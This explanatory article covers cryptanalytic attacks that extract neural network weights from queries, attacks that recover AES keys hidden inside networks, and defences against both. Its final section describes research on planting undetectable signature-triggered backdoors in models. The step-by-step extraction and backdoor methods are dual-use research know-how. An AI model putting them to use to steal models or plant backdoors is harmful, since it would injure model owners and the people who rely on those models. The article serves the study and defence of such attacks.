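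The attacker can find the bend with only a few queries. They measure the output and its slope at two points, such as x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 3, and calculate where the two straight lines meet. If the network's output there matches the calculation, the attacker has found a single bend. Otherwise there are several bends between the two points, and the attacker splits the interval and tries again.

At the critical point, the attacker measures how far the slope jumps in different directions.

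| Movement | Change in the unit's total per step | Jump in slope |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 2 | 2c |
| x₂ alone | −4 | 4c |
| x₁ and x₂ together | −2 | 2c |

The jumps for x₁ and x₂ alone show that the second weight is twice as large as the first. The jump for both together shows that the weights have opposite signs, since two weights of the same sign would have given 6c. Because c is unknown, the attacker learns only the ratio, 1 to −2. With weights of 1 and −2, the constant must be 0.5 for the total to be zero at (1.5, 1). The attacker now has x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, half the true total, and a larger outgoing weight can make up the difference.

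The attacker still doesn't know the unit's overall sign. The expression −x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5 is zero at the same points and gives the same jumps, but it switches the unit on where it should be off. With a single unit, the attacker could find the sign by looking for the flat side. In a larger network, the other units add their own slopes on both sides, so the attacker can pick out only the jump.

Once the attacker knows the whole first layer, including the signs, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as inputs to the second layer, much as a cryptanalyst peels off one round of a cipher. The attacker has less control from here on, because ReLUs never output negative numbers and a critical point doesn't reveal the weights from units that are off. For example, one critical point may reveal the weights from first-layer units 1, 2 and 4, and another those from units 1, 2 and 5. If the weights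 from units 1 and 2 have the same ratio at both points, the attacker assumes that both points belong to the same second-layer unit and combines the weights.

### Finding the signs one at a time

Each unit has two possible signs, so a layer of n units has 2ⁿ combinations. One wrong sign usually ruins the attack on the next layer. The 2020 attack had to search through these combinations. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁷⁷ of them, as many as the strongest version of AES has keys.

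Canales-Martínez and colleagues, including Shamir, developed a method they call the neuron wiggle, which tests each unit separately. Starting from one of the unit's critical points, the attacker takes a tiny step that changes this unit's total as much as possible and the other units' totals much less, then takes the opposite step from the same point. The ReLU blocks the unit's change on the side where the unit is off and lets it reach the output on the other side, so the unit is probably on where the output changes more.

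The other units can make the test give the wrong result. Suppose the target unit contributes 5 to the change in output when it is on, and the others together contribute 2. The output then changes by 7 on one side and by −2 on the other, and the attacker chooses correctly. If the others contribute −4, the changes are 1 and 4, and the attacker chooses wrongly. These contributions vary from one critical point to another, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. For a layer of 256 units, the attacker needs about 154,000 queries once the critical points are known.

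A quicker method usually works in the first two hidden layers. The attacker can solve linear equations for how strongly each unit affects the output, and a unit with zero effect is off. In the last hidden layer, each unit's outgoing weights are the same for every input, so more votes may not correct an error. The attacker can instead use a different set of equations to find all the signs in that layer at once.

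### What the CIFAR10 experiment recovered

The test network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1,249,802 parameters. It classified 52.49% of the CIFAR10 test photographs correctly, which is normal for such a simple design. The neuron wiggle got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong at first, but all ten votes were close, so the attacker would know which units to check again. Seven of the ten errors were in layers where the equations got every sign right.

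Shamir's abstracts give the running time as 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, a figure that is an estimate. The wiggle took an average of 234 seconds per unit, so eight layers would take about 32 minutes with a core for every unit in a layer. Testing the units one after another at that speed would take about five and a half days, still far less time than 2²⁵⁶ guesses would take.

More seriously, the experiment recovered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the ratios between each unit's weights, and they call the test a "sign-recovery attack". Shamir's Stanford abstract referred to demonstrating the method's "practical efficiency". By the RIKEN lecture, this had become a successful attack "to extract all the 1.2 million parameters", a phrase repeated in the Toronto abstract. That claim is wrong, because the experiment recovered 2,048 signs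 and the attacker was given almost everything else about the 1.2 million parameters.

Recovering the ratios, the missing step, was also harder than it looked. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) found that it became slower in deeper layers. On a network with 16 units per layer, they spent more than 36 hours on the fourth layer and recovered six of its units.

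### Getting past the third layer

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found that the earlier attacks stopped there partly because they had too few equations to solve for the weights. If only two units are on in some early layer, small changes to the input can reach later layers in only two independent directions. A later unit fed by three active units then has three unknown weights, but the attacker has only two equations. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique answer. Liu and colleagues keep all the possible solutions from each critical point and look for one that several points share, which lets them use at least 90% of the points.

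The earlier attacks also misclassified deeper units as part of the target layer. Deeper units can produce critical points with matching ratios, which Carlini and colleagues had assumed in 2020 could come only from the target layer. To detect deeper units, Liu and colleagues follow the surface on which a suspected unit switches. If the surface has a bend that the already recovered layers did not cause, the unit lies deeper.

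With these repairs, and with the equations and the wiggle combined to find the signs, they ran the whole attack from queries alone. Their CIFAR-10 network had eight hidden layers of eight units. In about 19 and a half hours on a desktop processor, with roughly 930 million queries, they recovered 99.90% of the weights that could affect the output. That percentage makes the attack look more successful than it was, because about 98% of this network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The copy's output is a better measure, and it was within 0.04% of the original's on nearly three quarters of the input space they tested.

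On a network with 16 units per layer, the full attack failed at the seventh layer. Computers store these numbers to about 16 digits, and the small rounding errors in each recovered layer disturb the recovery of the next. Liu and colleagues showed that their sign method works on the 256-unit network from Shamir's lecture, but only when they assumed, as Shamir and his co-authors had, that the rest was known.

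### When the network returns only a label

So far the attacker has seen the network's raw scores, but many services return only the winning class, such as "dog". Researchers call this the hard-label setting. The attacker can no longer measure slopes, or detect a critical point in the middle of the "dog" region, because the answer on both sides of it is "dog".

Shamir added this case to the lecture in Tel Aviv. The work behind it is by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, and Shamir is again a co-author. They use the decision boundary, whose position near natural images was the subject of Shamir's dimpled manifold model. Here its shape matters. It consists of flat pieces, and it bends where it meets a surface on which some unit switches. The attack looks for these bends:

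1. Take two inputs with different labels and keep halving the gap between them until they meet at the boundary.
2. Find another boundary point nearby and continue in a straight line through both.
3. When the line leaves the boundary, the boundary has bent, so a unit has just switched.
4. Measure the tilt of the boundary on each side of the bend.
5. Collect many bends and group those that fit the same unit.

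With three inputs, a first-layer unit switches on or off at a plane, and the decision boundary crosses that plane along a line. Many planes can contain the same line, so the attacker needs two different lines to determine the plane, whose tilt gives the ratios of the unit's weights. To find the overall sign of the weights, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions. On the side where the unit is on, its changes reach later layers, so the attacker tends to meet a bend caused by a later layer sooner on that side. Each walk gives only weak evidence, so the attacker needs between 100 and 1,000 starting points per unit.

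Carlini and colleagues reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. The best earlier hard-label attack had handled four hidden units. But this experiment was also not a complete attack. According to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the sign test on trained networks used the network's internal values to calculate the boundary's tilt and determine which units had switched. Carlini and colleagues later added a full demonstration using only labels, on an artificial network with untrained weights.

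In their 2025 paper, Ito and colleagues had also questioned whether the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack needs every unit to switch on and off occasionally, but in trained networks with 20 layers they found units that almost never did, and the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. A unit that is always off can safely be left out, but one that is always on still feeds the next layer, so an attacker who leaves it out gets that layer's weights wrong. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had seen no always-on units in their trained networks and expected later layers to absorb the effect of any that occurred. Ito and colleagues instead recover that effect from bends caused by units in the next layer. The copy is then correct as long as the always-on units stay on and the always-off units stay off.

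Their 2026 paper replaces the walks along the boundary with a calculation. A unit's weights help to set the boundary's tilt where the unit is on, so across many bends the tilt lines up more strongly with or against those weights on that side than on the side where the unit is off. The attacker has already measured the tilts, so the calculation needs no new queries. Ito and colleagues then used labels alone to copy trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. But these inputs were random noise, and natural images fill so little of the input space that the result is weak evidence of how well the copies would match the originals on real digits.

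### How far this is from a commercial model

The attacks above assume that the attacker can send any numbers as input. A service that accepts ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would not allow the tiny input changes these attacks depend on. The attacks also assume that the attacker knows how many layers and units the network has. In Toronto, Shamir announced an extension to unknown architectures, and two papers from September 2026 address the same problem: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and, for the convolutional networks common in image recognition, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*.

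Extending the attack to convolutional networks was probably harder than Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected. They thought it would work without changes, since a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer, but *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites several papers on these networks. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues considered sharp bends the only fundamental assumption, because a smooth function such as tanh has no critical points. That limit may be weakening too. At the Crypto conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented a paper on extracting networks with "non-linear activations".

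Defences against these attacks are new. Kurian and Aysu proposed Train to Defend, which they called the first, and by November 2026 *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) had described a way around it.

Copying a large language model this way is much further off. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed both transformers, the design behind these models, and text inputs as open problems. An attacker can measure slopes by making a pixel very slightly brighter, but can't change a word by a tiny amount. Large language models also have billions of weights, while the CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues copied from queries alone has about 25,000.

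## Can a neural network keep a cryptographic key secret?

Model extraction recovers the parameters a network learned in training. In a newer talk, *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir asks what happens when a designer deliberately puts an AES key among those parameters. He says that an attacker can recover the key from the obvious design after a few hundred queries, and that a small addition to the network prevents this. His proof that the addition works assumes the network computes with exact real numbers, which no computer does.

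Shamir gave the talk in Sofia in March 2025 under an earlier title, according to Real World Crypto's *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). He repeated it in Toronto that August, at RIKEN in January 2026 and in Barcelona in February. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), a paper for the Eurocrypt conference by Gerault, Hambitzer, Eyal Ronen and Shamir, contains the full results.

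### Digital ciphers on an analog machine

AES turns one string of bits into another and is defined only for inputs of 0s and 1s. A neural network adds and scales real numbers, so Shamir treats it as an analog computer in his Barcelona slides for *Deep Neural Cryptography*. He says people used analog machines for 2,000 years before switching completely to digital ones about 70 years ago. If someone implements AES as a neural network, an attacker can submit a "plaintext" with values such as 0.3 and −7 in place of bits, and the network will still return numbers.

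Cryptographers already know a milder version of this problem from side-channel attacks. A digital computer leaks analog signals, such as its power consumption, and attackers have used these to recover AES keys. With a neural network, the attacker can choose analog inputs as well as read analog outputs.

A designer might want a network to decrypt its input, check that a prompt comes from an authorised user, or hide a watermark in its output. Ordinary software running beside the network could do all of this. Shamir's practical reason for doing it inside the network is that dedicated neural-network chips, perhaps ones that compute with light, may become widespread. His theoretical reason is that cryptographers like to know how security changes with the model of computation.

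Shamir assumes throughout that the attacker can query the network but can't see its weights. Anyone who could see the weights could read the key.

### Finding a corner in three queries

The basic building block is the corner function. Three bits have eight possible combinations, which are the corners of a cube. A corner function is 1 at one chosen corner and 0 at the other seven, and a single ReLU unit can compute it. The slides give this example:

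f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

At corner 101, the total is 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. The total is 0 at 100, 001 and 111, and negative at the other four corners, so the ReLU returns 0 at all seven.

Suppose an attacker knows that a black box contains a corner function but doesn't know which corner is special. Each binary query that returns 0 rules out only one corner. If the attacker can use real numbers, they can start at the centre of the cube, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and add 3 to one coordinate at a time.

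| Query | Total before the ReLU | Output | Bit of the special corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The three answers give 101. The method works because the large coordinate outweighs the others, so the output is positive only if the unit adds that coordinate instead of subtracting it.

For an n-bit key, the attacker adds n to each coordinate in turn, which takes n queries instead of about 2ⁿ binary ones. For 128 bits, this means 128 queries instead of up to 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even a quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm on binary inputs would need about 2⁶⁴ steps. This gap is proven, whereas most claims of difficulty in the field rest on nobody having found a fast method. It also doesn't depend on high precision, since the values 3.5 and 0.5 are enough.

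Shamir asked several AI systems to draw a corner function for his slides, and presented the results under the heading of how intelligent current language models are. In August 2025 he showed an attempt by Google's Gemini. In February 2026 he added that a newer Google model, Nano Banana Pro, "finally got it right".

### Building AES and breaking it

Attempts to train a network to compute AES have always failed. According to Shamir's Toronto slides for *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the network memorises its examples and can't encrypt new inputs, because a good cipher destroys all the simple patterns. The designer therefore has to set the weights by hand.

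Everything in AES reduces to two kinds of small operation. One is XOR, which takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ. The other maps eight bits to eight bits, and its main example is the S-box, a fixed substitution table. XOR has two corners where the answer is 1, so two units are enough:

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

Each output bit of the S-box is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so the designer adds up 128 corner functions for each bit, or 1,024 units for all eight. Shamir and his colleagues call the result the natural implementation. It encrypts correctly whenever every input is 0 or 1, and "computes something weird otherwise".

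AES starts by XORing each plaintext bit x with a key bit k. For real numbers, the formula above gives the distance between x and k. The attacker sets x to 0.1, then to −0.1, and compares the two ciphertexts:

- If k is 0, both distances are 0.1. The rest of the network receives the same numbers both times, so the ciphertexts are identical.
- If k is 1, the distances are 0.9 and 1.1, and the ciphertexts will usually differ.

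Shamir calls this a jitter attack and describes it as a stronger form of ordinary differential cryptanalysis, which only lets the attacker flip whole bits. In a sample run in the code notes for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), the attack recovers all 128 key bits with 512 pairs of queries.

An obvious fix is to clip every input to the range from 0 to 1, which two more ReLUs can do. The −0.1 then becomes 0, and the comparison no longer works. But the attacker can target the S-box instead. If an S-box output bit is 1, the input is at the peak of some corner function, and a small nudge changes the output. If the bit is 0, the nudge has no effect, as long as each corner function stays at zero for a short distance around the other corners, as 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5) does. So the nudge leaves the ciphertext unchanged only when all eight output bits are 0, which in AES happens for just one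 S-box input, 01010010.

The attacker tries different values for one byte of plaintext, nudging each, until the ciphertext stops moving. If this happens at 11001010, then

key byte = 11001010 XOR 01010010 = 10011000

Repeating this for all 16 bytes gives the whole key. The sample run for clipped inputs uses 4,096 pairs of queries, or 256 pairs per byte.

Shamir (2025), in the *Deep Neural Cryptography* abstract for RIKEN, reports that the attack succeeded on all 1,000 randomly chosen AES-128 keys. In July 2026 the organisation behind Eurocrypt published the code with a badge marking the results as reproduced. The attack can also be adapted from ReLU to the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, because a smooth XOR has the same symmetry around the key bit. The Toronto slides include this version.

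### Fading to black

Shamir says he and his colleagues doubted at first that any defence could work, since no perfect defence against side-channel attacks is known. Ideally, the network would round every input to 0 or 1 before doing anything else. A ReLU network can't do this because its output is continuous, so as the input goes from 0 to 1, the output must pass through every value in between.

Their solution resembles a scene change in a theatre, where the stage stays dark while stagehands move the furniture, until the new scene is ready. The network still passes through the values in between, but all its outputs are zero while it does.

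First, the designer puts each input through a steeper step:

STEP(x) = 3·[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

This gives exactly 0 for anything below a third and 1 for anything above two thirds. Only inputs between these limits can reach AES as a value other than 0 or 1. Shamir calls this region the danger zone. An input vector is in the danger zone if any of its coordinates is.

Second, the network computes a mask, which is the sum over all inputs of

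RECT(x) = 3·[ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)]

The slides omit the factor of 3 from this formula, but without it the mask would not reach 1. RECT is 0 at inputs 0 and 1, and 1 throughout the danger zone. The network in effect subtracts the mask from every output and sets negative results to zero. Before the subtraction, a second set of steps limits the outputs of AES to between 0 and 1, because a larger value could remain positive after the mask is subtracted.

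With one unusual input and every other input an ordinary bit, the results are as follows.

| Unusual input | After the step | Mask | An output that would otherwise be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The proof shows that an attacker could compute the answer to any real-valued query without the network. In the danger zone, the answer is all zeros. Elsewhere, the attacker can round the inputs to bits, query an ordinary copy of AES with the same key, and subtract the mask, which depends only on the inputs. Real-valued queries therefore reveal no more than binary ones. "Provably secure" here means as secure as AES, which nobody has proved secure.

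The protection requires little extra computation. It adds a fixed number of layers, plus a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. According to the code notes, it slows encryption by 2.8% for a single block and 0.3% for a batch of 10,000. Decrypting such a batch takes about 11 milliseconds, compared with 539 for a run of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019.

Shamir also says that the method automatically protects a network's other weights from extraction. This can only apply to networks whose inputs are bits. An image classifier protected this way that takes brightness as a number between 0 and 1 would return zeros for any picture with a mid-grey pixel.

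### What rounding does to the proof

Schneier (2025) posted the abstract of an early version of the paper on his blog, in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected to the word "analog". He pointed out that current networks run on the same logic gates as any other program, so they never handle true real numbers.

This objection doesn't show that the natural implementation is secure. A 16-bit number format has more than 60,000 finite values, including many close to 0 and 1, and Shamir and his colleagues ran their attacks on ordinary digital computers. But the objection matters for the defence, because a proof about real numbers may not hold for rounded ones.

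Kim and Lee turned this into an attack in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026). They found an input value that the protected network fails to round to a bit, and used it to recover the first round key of protected AES-128, which is also the whole key, in 128 queries.

Large inputs show how such a failure can happen. In float16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers around 300 are 0.25 apart. If the attacker submits 300, the computer rounds 300 − 1/3 to 299.75 and 300 − 2/3 to 299.25. The difference should be a third but comes out as a half, so the step returns 1.5 instead of 1. The mask is no help, because its rounding errors cancel:

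300 − 299.75 − 299.25 + 299 = 0

The unprotected AES inside the network then receives 1.5. Its first XOR gives 1.5 if the key bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1, and nothing hides the effects of that difference.

A more precise format has the same problem, but at larger values. In the usual 32-bit format, it occurs at around 3 million. Kim and Lee confirmed that their attack works in four formats, including the 64-bit one.

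The proof still holds for exact real numbers, but Kim and Lee's attack undercuts the claim that the defence is "completely practical", since any deployed network will use rounded numbers. Kim and Lee block their own attack by adding a clamp that keeps every finite input between 0 and 1 before the step. The clamp leaves the cipher and the original proof unchanged, but nobody has yet proved that the repaired network is safe in finite precision.

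They also extended the attack on the unprotected version. The 256-bit key of AES-256 consists of its first two round keys, and they say that earlier attacks had recovered only the first. They recover the second with about 2³⁹ (550 billion) queries. The code published with the Eurocrypt paper encrypts up to 2.9 million blocks a second with AES-128, so at a similar speed the queries would take a few days.

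In *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, Kim (2026) had already reported recovering complete keys for all three AES key sizes, again with 100% success on 1,000 keys per size. This seems to contradict Kim and Lee (a different Kim). The most likely explanation is that the attacker in *Assessing Geometric Security* had more access, since the paper reports using 128 queries per round and lists "synthetic oracle model" among its keywords.

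Designers could also avoid the problem by not running the cipher as a network. In *A Built-in Crypto Expert for Artificial Intelligence*, Weng, Weng and Li (2026) put a network version of AES inside a language model during training, so that the model learns which pieces of text to encrypt. After training, they replace the network version with ordinary digital AES, which accepts only bits. This wouldn't be possible on a chip that can run only neural networks, so Shamir's construction would still be needed there.

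### Who "missed all the fun"?

In both sets of slides, Shamir says that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered only inputs of 0 and 1 in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). He writes that they were "technically correct" but "missed all the fun". The paper set out to answer a different question.

Goldwasser and her colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. They show that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that guarantees approval after tiny changes to an application. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The network checks whether part of each application is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the network gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the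 secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoor changes the answer.

Shamir's description fits the formal proof of this construction, which assumes binary inputs. But Goldwasser and colleagues add that the network can handle real inputs by using only the sign of each number. They build their networks from threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1 and so can round perfectly, which ReLUs can't. Another of their constructions takes real-valued inputs directly. They also had no secret key to protect inside the network, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

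His point does apply to anyone who builds the signature check from ReLUs. An attacker who knows no valid binary signature might then find a "signature" made of fractions that the network accepts. In his slides, Shamir offers the same remedy for this case, forcing the answer to "invalid" throughout the danger zone. With this change, anyone who could forge a real-valued signature could turn it into a binary one and break the original scheme, at least in exact arithmetic.
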